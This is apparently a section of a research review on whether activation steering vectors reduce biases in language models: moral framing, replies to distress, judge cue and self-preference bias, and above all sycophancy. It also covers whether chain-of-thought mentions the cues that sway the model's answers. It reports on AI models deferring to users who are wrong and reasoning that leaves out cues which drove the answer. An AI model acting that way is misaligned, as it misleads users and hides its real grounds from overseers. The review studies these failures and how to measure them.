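A vector meant to change how a model reasons may only change how often it approves of actions. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) tried to separate these effects with a dataset that varies both the type of reasoning and the correct answer. Half of the questions cite a rule when asking whether an action is acceptable, and the other half cite the action's outcomes. Within each half, the action is acceptable in half of the cases and wrong in the rest. A classifier therefore can't identify the rule-based questions by learning which actions are acceptable.

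Shi trained one linear probe to recognise the reasoning style of the question and another to recognise the right verdict, and used their weights as directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each direction correlated strongly with its own label (0.86 or more) and hardly at all with the other label. This shows that the activations hold the two kinds of information along different directions, but the style direction could still affect more than style.

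The steering results suggest that the style direction also affects approval. Shi added this direction to Qwen's residual stream at layer 10 and measured the change in the log-odds of "acceptable" or "yes" against "unacceptable" or "no".

| Question refers to | Action is | Strength | Change in log-odds of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.0 |
| A rule | Wrong | +60 | +2.9 |
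| Consequences | Acceptable | −60 | −0.6 |
| Consequences | Wrong | −60 | −1.4 |

The vector raised Qwen's approval of both the actions the rule permits and those it forbids, and the rise was larger for the forbidden ones. Shi calls this a rule-acceptance bias. If the vector had made Qwen apply rules more carefully, approval should have risen for permitted actions and fallen for forbidden ones. The supposed style direction also raised approval of acceptable, rule-framed actions more than the verdict direction did (2.0 compared with 1.1).

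Overall accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.0%, but this is weak evidence of better reasoning. The unsteered model approved too rarely. In questions about consequences, it labelled only 18.3% of acceptable actions as acceptable, so a general push toward approval would correct many of these errors.

Shi's main argument against a general push toward approval comes from ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the consequences support opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of medicine for a child or for a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving it to the older patient is acceptable under a first-come-first-served rule but unacceptable if the aim is to save the most years of life. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from four out of ten to seven and changed none of the answers to the questions about consequences. A general push toward approval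 could also produce this pattern, by correcting mistaken "unacceptable" answers to the rule-framed questions while leaving confident "unacceptable" answers to the others unchanged. Shi notes that the model's confidence could explain why the answers about consequences did not change.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A second set of results for the same layer and strength has the opposite sign for rule-framed questions, with changes of −1.1 for acceptable actions and −0.1 for wrong ones. The style probe also responds partly to set phrases. On newly written questions it was right 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. On prompts that cited neither rules nor outcomes, the model's position along the style direction did not predict which kind of reasoning it used.

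Sauter and Schirmer's experiment can't separate reasoning from approval either, because in all the scenarios used to build their vectors, more sensitivity to context meant more willingness to break a rule. A better test would include some scenarios where the context is a reason to break a rule and others where it is a reason to keep it. A vector for sensitivity should strengthen the effect of context in both kinds of scenario, while a vector for approval would move every verdict in the same direction.

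### Steadier reasoning paths

A model might judge more consistently if it kept to one line of moral reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason in four steps. Another model divided 100 points at each step among five ethical frameworks, including ones based on duties, outcomes and character. The drift rate, the share of pairs of consecutive steps in which the highest-scoring framework changed, was between 55% and 58% for GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The leading framework often received only about 35 points, so a small change in emphasis can count as a switch.

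The models were more easily persuaded when their reasoning had drifted, though this test used only 40 reasoning paths. After arguments that reframed the consequences, appealed to authority or played on emotion, they reported changing their judgment in 88.3% of cases with drift and 68.3% of cases without it. For arguments about consequences alone, the rates were 80% and 40%.

The steering vector was the difference between average activations for consistent and drifting paths. Huang, Kwak and An added it to stored activations and used a probe to estimate which frameworks the altered activations represented. At the best layer, the estimated drift fell by 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen. But the models never continued computing from the altered activations, so the experiment did not test whether their written reasoning would have drifted less. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds.

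They also steered the models at different layers during text generation and measured how much more accurate the consistent paths were than the drifting ones. This advantage grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen but fell from 1.3 to −0.2 points in Llama. These small changes may not come from steering, because only the steered models ran with their weights compressed to four bits.

Consistent reasoning may not be a good target. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, the average accuracy of step-by-step reasoning was 60.8% when the models could combine frameworks and 53.4% when they had to keep to one. If mixing frameworks helps a model account for competing considerations, a vector that suppresses mixing could make its verdicts more consistent but worse.

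There is very little evidence that steering can remove framing effects from moral judgment. The clearest effect of steering on moral choices comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and 32 scenarios, and it looks like a general change in willingness to break rules. None of the three steering experiments tests whether a verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. Researchers could test this with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts, since two of their four models have open weights. One fixed vector would probably not be enough, because small edits moved verdicts in both directions with no overall tendency toward either, so a vector that corrected one verdict would make another worse.

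### Replies to people in distress

Wording can change how models respond to distress, as well as their moral verdicts. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 ambiguous messages about distress, each in a plain version and five framed ones. They classified the replies of seven small models, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, as either restrained and supportive or interpretive, meaning that the reply went further in interpreting the person's state. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 35% of replies to plain messages were interpretive, compared with 96% of replies to messages written like clinical notes.

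Some of this difference may be appropriate. In one example, the plain message comes from a person who feels "emotionally unsettled". The clinical version begins "Patient reports", so it appears to come from a professional, who may want an interpretation. Another version adds new information, a worry that the feelings could affect the person's relationships and daily life.

Bedoui and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between restrained and interpretive replies, and subtracted it at strengths up to 2. Moderate strengths reduced interpretive replies in several models, particularly Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, without substantially increasing weak or disengaged replies. At higher strengths, interpretive replies partly returned in several models, so a stronger edit doesn't always give a stronger correction. The researchers used only 50 prompts per model and did not compare the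 vector with random ones.

The vector contrasts two styles of reply, so it may reduce interpretation under every framing without narrowing the gap between framings. If it lowered both of the Gemma model's rates by 20 points, to 15% and 76%, the 61-point gap between the two versions would remain. Bedoui and colleagues do not report whether the gap narrowed, so their results show some control over the style of the replies but not over the framing effect.

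### Surface cues in model judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled steering experiment on wording. Seven judges scored the same answers from 1 to 10, one at a time, with and without cues such as cited authority, extra length, other reviewers' opinions or a claim about which model wrote the answer. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. The unfavourable versions lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points, the unfavourable authority cue by 0.79 and the unfavourable length cue by 0.60. Favourable cues had little effect on average.

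The researchers found a direction for each cue by comparing the judge's activations with and without the cue, using only answers whose score had moved by at least two points. They tested steering on three of the unfavourable cues. Adding a cue's direction while the judge read a clean answer lowered the score much as the cue itself did. Subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score close to its original level. The researchers chose steering strengths that kept at least 93% of the outputs valid scores and the ranking of the answers reasonably intact.

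Random vectors of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. In *CogBias*, random vectors reduced bias almost as much as the learned ones, so the evidence that direction matters is much stronger here. When Xu and colleagues swapped in the vector for a different cue, it had 40–50% of the matching vector's effect, still about three to four times that of a random vector. Part of each direction is therefore specific to its cue, but a substantial part is shared. The shared part could be a general push toward lower scores. If so, subtracting the vector from every answer would also raise the scores of answers without a cue.

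Xu and colleagues present steering as a test of what causes the bias, not as a way to remove it. An operator would first have to find the affected answers, and the steering directions can help. A classifier that used these directions to predict which answers would lose at least one point reached an AUROC of 0.82 on three new benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

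The researchers attached each cue regardless of the answer's quality, so the cues in their data carried no information about quality. In ordinary use, however, a real citation may support a claim, and a poor rating from most reviewers may be deserved. When a cue is irrelevant and separate from the answer, such as a line naming the model that wrote the answer, a developer can simply delete the cue before the judge reads the text.

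## Whether an intervention removes the bias or shifts answers in general

A bias score can fall without the model becoming less biased. Suppose a test counts how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, and an edit lowers the rate from 80% to 40%. The edit may have reduced the model's deference to users, as intended. Or it may have made the model less willing to agree with anything, including true statements. If the model answers with a letter, the edit may have pushed it toward A or B regardless of what the letters stand for. An edit that disrupts the model enough would also lower the rate by making its answers random.

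These explanations predict different results on cases that an ordinary sycophancy test leaves out.

| Effect of the edit | User is wrong | User is right | Options swap places | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less deference | Agrees less | Still agrees | Same content chosen | Little effect |
| Less agreement of any kind | Agrees less | Agrees less | Same content chosen | Little effect |
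| Push toward one letter | Depends on the letter | Depends on the letter | Content may change | Little effect |
| General damage | Closer to chance | Closer to chance | Content may change | Similar effect |

No single test separates all four. In particular, a learned vector that works much better than random ones has ruled out only general damage.

### Both sides of the same topic

In a dual-stance evaluation, the user takes one side of a topic in one conversation and the opposite side in another. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is following the user. If a model agrees that the Earth is round but denies that it is flat, it has a good reason to agree, and an edit against sycophancy should preserve that agreement.

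*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on 25 topics. The model was prompted to reply as a friend in a casual conversation, with "yes" or "no" and then an explanation. On seven topics, including cats and dogs, it agreed with both sides 93% of the time on average. The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed.

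At the main strength, steering cut agreement on those seven topics by 89%. It also cut agreement by 14% on true statements that the model had accepted about equally often before steering. Across all six topics with a clear scientific consensus, agreement with the true side fell by 20%. The steered model agreed less often that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. A test with only the false sides would have missed this loss, because the unsteered model already rejected them more than 94% of the time.

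The vector therefore lowers agreement in general, but much more on some topics than on others. The gap between the two reductions was 75 points with the learned vector and only 7 with a random one, so the unevenness depends on the vector's direction.

Buchan also found that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the main directions of variation in the two sets of activations had a similarity of 0.15, whereas random splits of the same activations averaged 0.32. Yet the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both sets. Buchan concludes that it may be possible to detect a distinction in the residual stream without being able to control it by intervening there.

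The difference between the two sets may partly reflect their subject matter. The sycophantic topics, unlike the factual ones, are mostly matters of taste, while a random split puts both kinds of topic in each set. The vector may also partly encode how plausible a claim is. Buchan recorded the activations before the first generated token, so repeated trials of one prompt should give the same activation. The vector then compares prompts that the model tends to reject, such as the flat-Earth claim, with prompts that it tends to accept. Neither point changes the main result that steering made the model deny more true statements.

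How much steering reduced agreement with true statements also depended on the prompt. When Buchan dropped the friend persona and asked neutrally, agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering, and the model still accepted every true statement. Adding the vector at half the main strength then lowered agreement with true statements to 70%. With the friend persona, the loss at that strength was only 3%.

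### Verdicts that a judge should keep

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Like agreement, it can be justified, because that text is sometimes better. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, and a majority of three other models decided which was better. The researchers kept only comparisons with the same verdict in both orders.

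Some steering vectors came from average differences between biased and unbiased choices, and others came from optimisation, which adjusts a vector until the model gives a desired answer. One version of the prompt included labels identifying which summary the judge had written. The baselines were direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a prompt warning about self-preference.

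The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed. Because there are only two summaries, reversing a biased verdict corrects it, and reversing a verdict of either other kind makes it wrong. If the three groups are the same size, the last column can be calculated from the others, and the unedited judge would score 67%.

| Method | Own summary, biased | Own summary, justified | Other summary, justified | Correct afterwards |
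|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, authors labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 | 61 |
| Mean difference, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 | 62 |
| Optimised, authors labelled | 23 | 78 | 83 | 21 |
| Optimised, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 | 67 |
| DPO | 49 | 11 | 8 | 77 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0 | 100 | 88 | 4 |

Three of the four vectors corrected 97% of the biased verdicts, but none would have made this judge more accurate overall. The mean-difference vectors acted almost like an instruction to choose the summary the judge did not write. Such an instruction would reverse every verdict in favor of the judge's own text and leave the others unchanged. DPO corrected half as many biased verdicts but did far less harm elsewhere. However, it had the advantage of training on all three kinds of case.

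The figures for the warning are hard to believe, because a prompt that reverses every justified choice of the judge's own summary should also reverse some of the biased ones. The last two entries may be shares of verdicts kept rather than reversed, in which case the warning had almost no effect.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation for the optimised vectors is that the optimisation used only comparisons in which the other summary was better, and rewarded choosing that summary. It therefore did not penalise a vector for overturning a justified verdict.

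### When the letters account for the effect

On a test with lettered options, even a large and repeatable effect may have little to do with the bias. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) built sycophancy vectors for SmolLM3-3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from 450 questions in which the user states an opinion. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of them. On 300 new questions, the unedited SmolLM3 gave the agreeing option an average probability of 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.57, but adding it, which should have made the model more sycophantic, also lowered it, to 0.65.

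The cause was that adding the vector shifted the log-odds of A against B by about 3.5 toward A, and subtracting it shifted them by about 3.4 toward B. Suppose a model gives the agreeing option a probability of 0.9 whichever letter it has. A shift of 3.5 toward A raises that probability to almost 1 when the agreeing option is A and lowers it to 0.21 when it is B. The average drops to about 0.6, and an equal shift toward B has the same result.

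To test whether the push followed the letter or the option's text, the researchers swapped the options. A preference for a letter should stay with that letter, while a preference for an option's text should move to the other letter. If the two effects add, half the difference between the shifts in the two orders gives the part that follows the text, and half their sum gives the part that stays with the letter and its position. The first two numeric columns in the table show the measured shift toward A in log-odds.

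| Model and strength | Original order | Options swapped | Follows the text | Stays with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, +3 | 3.53 | −1.41 | 2.47 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3, −3 | −3.41 | 1.22 | −2.32 | −1.10 |
| OLMo 3, +3 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| OLMo 3, −3 | −1.61 | 0.13 | −0.87 | −0.74 |
| Tülu 3, +3 | −0.22 | −1.49 | 0.64 | −0.86 |
| Tülu 3, −3 | 0.02 | 0.82 | −0.40 | 0.42 |

In SmolLM3, most of the vector's effect depends on an option's text rather than its letter. Two thirds of the questions offered "Agree" as A and "Disagree" as B, and the vector shifted answers toward the word "Agree" even when siding with the user meant choosing "Disagree". In Tülu 3, two opposite effects almost cancel when the options are in their original order, so a researcher who never swapped them would have found hardly any letter effect.

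A comparison with random vectors would not have exposed the problem. At strengths of +3 and −3, the learned vector changed the log-odds of the agreeing option in SmolLM3 by −1.00 and −1.33, whereas random vectors of the same length changed them by an average of +0.06 and −0.13. When the researchers steered only the model's reply tokens, the push toward a letter nearly vanished, but so did most of the effect on the agreeing option. Its log-odds then changed by +0.06 and −0.11, about the same as with the random vectors, although those were applied to every token.

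*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes one way a steering vector can pick up answer labels. Its models decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When they got contradictions wrong, they nearly always answered "entailment", so a contrast between successes and failures is also a contrast between the two labels. To find out which contrast a vector has captured, the researchers apply it to questions that follow a different logical rule. In one version of the method, steering lowered accuracy on entailment questions to 44.2%, which suggests that the vector had mostly overridden the label.

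### Whether the model uses the edited value

Swapping the labels on the answer options tests whether a steering vector changes what the model concludes or only the label it outputs. If the vector makes the model prefer the sounder option, the model should still choose that option under its new label. A vector that only promotes one label should keep the model choosing that label, even though it now marks a different option.

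In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a comparable test on a task with known rules. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a series of moves and write the state after each one. They changed the model's internal value for one state, left the written text as it was, and let the model process the next move. In two versions of the task, the model applied the move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the move, the next state changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had simply promoted one answer.

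Shih and colleagues got a different result with ordinary steering vectors, which made Qwen put verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish. The vectors recovered 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of copying in activations from a correct run at all the remaining layers. But they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two runs' activations at the steered layer, and vectors of a natural length had very little effect. Steering can therefore produce the right answer without restoring the activation that normally leads to it. Likewise, a vector that yields an unbiased answer may not have removed the bias.

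The random-vector control also gave different results in the two models. Llama responded mainly to the vector for its task, while Qwen responded to several structured directions of the same length.

### Disturbance and free text

Random vectors are still a necessary control because they sometimes reproduce most of an effect, as they did in *CogBias*. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports an extreme case on a different subject. Models steered with a supposed pain vector pressed a sham relief button again more often than a working one, as they might if they were seeking relief. The gap was 58 points, but a random vector produced a gap of 52. The pain vector left factual recall intact, with 138 of 200 answers correct compared with 137 without steering, so normal scores on a knowledge test don't show that an effect is specific.

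Disturbing a model can also push its answers toward one option rather than toward chance. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that injecting vectors for various concepts into Qwen and Llama made both models more likely to answer "no" to unrelated yes/no questions. If other vectors have the same effect, almost any of them would appear to reduce sycophancy on a test where "yes" means agreeing with the user.

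Yang, Zehr and colleagues also tested free-text replies, which avoid answer letters. They gave their models 20 prompts, such as one with the claim that blood is blue inside the body, and another model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the vector raised SmolLM3's score from 23 to 50, compared with a score of 27 for random vectors, so the vector does affect more than letters. Subtracting it lowered the score by only 6 points, with a standard error of 4. Every prompt ended by asking the model to agree with something doubtful, so a vector for agreement in general would have produced the same results. Distinguishing it from a vector for sycophancy would require prompts with true claims.

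Free text is harder to grade because a reply can mention the correct answer while giving it up. For example, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) found that searching replies for the correct answer underestimated, by 18 and 24 percentage points, how often models gave in.

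### Checking a direction before steering

Aamir and Bin Adil also propose checks to run before any steering. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged each answer in four ways, such as asking whether the model was sure or claiming to be an expert. The models abandoned right answers for wrong ones in 42% and 43% of cases. When the first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one in only 12.5% and 14% of cases.

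The candidate direction was the average difference between activations just before the model gave in and just before it held firm, calculated within each question. The researchers then took four steps:

1. They left out one question at a time, fitted the direction on the others and tested it on the one left out.
2. They repeated this 20 times with shuffled labels.
3. They applied the same procedure to a difference that certainly exists, between prompts with and without a challenge.
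4. They set the pass mark in advance, at an AUROC of at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to fit it but 0.53 on held-out questions. Qwen's activations have 1,536 dimensions, so the difference between two groups' average activations can separate 52 examples under almost any labels.

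With the full data, both directions failed. Qwen's reached 0.58, just above the shuffled threshold of 0.57, and Llama's reached 0.55, below its threshold of 0.58. The known difference, used as a control, scored a perfect 1.00 in both models, but it is very easy to detect because a challenged prompt contains an extra turn of conversation. The control therefore does not show that the method would detect a subtle signal.

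Aamir and Bin Adil planned to intervene only on a direction that passed their test, and none did, so they ran no intervention. Steering might still have changed the answers. The result also covers only two very small models and one token position. It does show that a direction can look convincing on the data used to build it but predict barely anything on other data.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

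All these checks test for side effects that a researcher already suspects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, searched more widely. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness or initiative, at five strengths on 96 prompts. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Each entry in the resulting map of side effects is the slope of one behaviour's score against steering strength. The researchers kept only the steering vectors that changed their target behaviour, which left 47 to 52 per model.

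Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern in which replies became more elaborate or more terse. Reply length itself accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

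Similarity between two vectors predicted these effects poorly. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs in this way. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both signs correctly. Measures of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation. A vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction also did not predict how much the vector would affect refusals.

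Ong and colleagues obtained better forecasts by estimating what the vector becomes in later layers. From ordinary, unsteered text they learned a linear map $W$ from activations at the edited layer to activations four or five layers later, and a probe $r_j$ that recognises behaviour $j$ there. The predicted effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts were less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mainly on how sensitive the affected behaviour was to steering in general. The method gives a forecast for every behaviour, but the main evaluation covered only the 37 to 46 per model that a probe could recognise reliably. A developer could use the forecasts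 to decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests because about a quarter of the signs are wrong.

The map depends on a model's scores, and human raters reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. Scores for single replies also cannot reveal position bias.

### Better contrasts and narrower edits

These failures might come from crude vectors rather than from steering itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes improving the vectors by balancing the labels among successes and failures, removing directions that directly raise a label's logit, and adding examples with the labels swapped. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which argues that probes and steering do not act on concepts, also balances labels by averaging its contrasts over both orders of the options.

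Balancing the letters removes a known flaw, but it is not enough. Yang, Zehr and colleagues balanced them exactly, and their vector still pushed SmolLM3 toward a letter by 3.5. Later layers can apparently produce a letter preference from a vector that has none built in. The second improvement has the same limit because it removes only direct effects on the output. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, most of the biased effect was indirect. Ong and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which making vectors perpendicular did not stop them from interfering with each other's behaviours.

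The case for narrower edits is stronger, since Genadi and colleagues had more success steering selected attention heads than the residual stream. Buchan accepts that a few heads may encode the distinction between deference and justified agreement, and that it may become diluted in the stream. If so, steering those heads should reduce sycophancy without affecting responses to true statements. If the distinction instead emerges as the model writes its answer, steering heads at one layer should also fail. Buchan leaves this experiment to future work. Narrowing an edit can also remove its intended effect along with its side effects, as happened when Yang, Zehr and colleagues steered only SmolLM3's reply.

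Specific edits seem possible for some behaviours. Buchan cites research in which a single direction controlled refusal in 13 models and appeared specific to refusal. The state edit by Shih and colleagues was also specific, but they had trained the model to write down its state at every step, which gave them a compact value to change. Position bias and sycophancy may have no such value. A researcher with a promising edit to a few attention heads could easily check whether it is specific, because a dual-stance test only requires asking about the other side of each topic.

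## How far the findings carry to other models and tasks

An edit that passes every check on one benchmark may still fail on other questions, tasks or models. An edit transfers to new items if the same vector or set of heads works on fresh questions from the dataset that produced it, and to a new task if it also works on another benchmark or kind of text. It transfers to a related bias if, for example, a vector built from false claims also reduces agreement with opinions. A recipe transfers if researchers repeat the whole procedure on another model, with a new vector or a new search for heads, and get a similar result.

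If an edit doesn't transfer between models, a developer can repeat the search for each one, but an edit that fails on new items is useless.

### New questions from the same dataset

Steering vectors are unreliable even on two-option questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of such questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. For each set, they built a mean-difference vector from 250 questions and added it while the model answered 500 others. They then measured how much the vector shifted the model's preference towards the answer showing the behaviour. The average shift was in the intended direction, but about a third of individual answers shifted the other way. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

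An average can hide the questions on which an edit makes the bias worse. Suppose a vector lowers the log-odds of agreeing with the user by 1.5 on two thirds of questions and raises them by 0.6 on the rest. The average falls by 0.8, even though the model has become more sycophantic on a third of the questions.

The training activations partly predict which datasets will cause trouble. If $u_i$ is the difference between the activations for the two answers to question $i$, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences, then the directional agreement for that question is

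$$\cos(u_i, v) = \frac{u_i\cdot v}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A dataset with the two differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) and another with (1, 2) and (1, −2) both average to the steering vector (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with that vector in the first dataset but only 0.45 in the second, where the vector misses most of what separates the two answers to any one question. Braun and colleagues found larger effects and fewer reversals in datasets with high agreement, like the first, and in datasets where the two groups of activations lay far apart along $v$ compared with the spread inside each group.

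A developer can calculate both quantities before steering, but neither shows that the vector represents the intended behaviour. For example, if "yes" is nearly always the answer that shows the behaviour, the differences will agree well because nearly all of them contrast "yes" with "no".

Vectors computed from different random samples of 5 to 30 training examples varied widely, while those from samples of 200 to 500 were almost identical. Beacon's vector came from only 45 items, so a different 45 might have produced a noticeably different vector.

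Braun (2025) studied the same model and datasets in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and attributed the failures to behaviours that no single direction represents well. Braun also cites Tan and colleagues, who found that some behaviours could not be steered at all and that vectors often lost their effect when the prompt changed.

### New wordings of the same task

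Changing the prompt did much less damage in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which used function vectors. These vectors make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms. Each one is the average activation after prompts with solved examples minus the average after prompts without them. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf wrote eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =" for antonyms, and applied the vector from each template to the other seven. Nadaf did this in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

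In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 74% on both old and new templates. On past tenses it fell from 89% to 79%, and on translation into Spanish from 83% to 66%, the largest loss. These are the best results over all layers and strengths, so accuracy with one fixed setting would likely be lower. A vector that worked well on its own template usually worked on the others too (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93), which suggests that most failures came from a weak vector rather than the new wording.

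Nadaf found that the similarity between two templates' vectors hardly predicted whether one would work in place of the other. Once the analysis accounted for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation. Similarly, Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt and found that the vectors performed about equally well, even though some pairs were almost perpendicular. Similarity between finished vectors is therefore uninformative, unlike agreement among the training differences.

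Function vectors may be an easy case, because the model already has the ability and the vector only has to trigger it. A position or framing bias may take different forms under different wordings.

### New benchmarks and kinds of writing

The evidence that findings on position bias carry over to new benchmarks is encouraging. Intervening on Mukherjee and Sitaram's position heads reduced the bias gap about as much on other benchmarks as on the one used to find them. Shaik and colleagues trained flip probes on JudgeBench and applied them unchanged to 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.85. Flips occurred in 17–38% of pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 32–50% on JudgeBench, so the probes had not merely learned the flip rate. However, this result only shows that the probes can still predict flips, and is not evidence that an edit to the model would still prevent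 them.

In both tests, the model still compares two answers. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) changed the task in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built vectors for 36 writing styles from replies to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and then used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the models wrote summaries and emails.

Many styles became weaker, more of them in summaries than in emails. Addressing the reader as "you" and organising the text under headers transferred badly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger. Some of these changes would have appeared even if the vectors had transferred well. Subbiah and colleagues chose each vector's layer and strength by its score on five of the short questions, so a high score on those questions was partly luck. Tweet style started among the weakest traits,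 so it had more room to rise. The researchers also graded the summaries and emails with a different model and scale.

They then compared several ways of applying up to four vectors at once. With every method, the intended styles became much weaker overall as the number of vectors grew. A developer who used three separate vectors to correct position bias, label bias and sycophancy could run into the same problem.

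### Where the vector comes from and where it is used

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, separately varied where a steering vector came from and where it was applied. Their models answered multiple-choice questions containing a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a tip from an insider. The steering was meant to make the models mention the cue in their written reasoning. It worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. There, the share of answers that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on reasoning puzzles (BBH) and 6 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

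A vector built on one dataset and applied to a second had about the same effect as a vector built on the second. Across the three models, the transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the second dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with its effect on the first dataset. For vectors transferred between cues, the corresponding correlations were 0.87 and 0.11.

The high correlations are inflated because the researchers measured both vectors' effects against the same unsteered answers, so chance variation in those answers shifts both effects together. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for cues, partly because the samples were smaller. After a correction for sample size, a perfect correlation remained possible in both cases, though the estimate for cues is very imprecise.

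The researchers also chose a separate layer for each vector, so the settings differ in depth as well as in cue or dataset. Still, the vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B that had no effect on the datasets they came from increased acknowledgement on GPQA. A developer who tests a vector on its source dataset can therefore reject one that would work elsewhere or accept one that would not, and learns more by testing it on the task where it will be used.

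The steering also barely changed how often the model followed the cue. On GPQA, Gemma-3 12B picked the suggested wrong option in 71% of cases before steering and 70% after. On MMLU, the share rose from 32% to 35%, even though the model mentioned the cue in 89% of its answers after steering, up from 62%.

### False claims and opinions

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether a single steering vector could reduce sycophancy about both facts and opinions in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it and the user objects. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant stays neutral and the user objects. For each type of conversation, the researchers built a steering vector by comparing 500 replies that gave in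 with 500 that held firm.

In Gemma, the vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each could change either kind by 63 to 82 percentage points over the range of strengths tested. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked much better on its own kind of sycophancy.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Vector of the same type | Vector of the other type |
|---|---|---|
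| Range of factual sycophancy | 22 points | 11 points |
| Range of opinion sycophancy | 59 points | 19 points |

The probe results were similar. A probe trained on Gemma's factual conversations reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the opinion conversations, while the equivalent Llama probe reached 0.61.

In Llama, a developer who tested a vector only on false claims would overestimate its effect on sycophancy about opinions. The remaining effect is harder to interpret because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, yet each still changed the other kind of sycophancy, as the role vectors of Kelkar and colleagues did. A comparison with random vectors would show how much of this effect depends on the vectors' direction.

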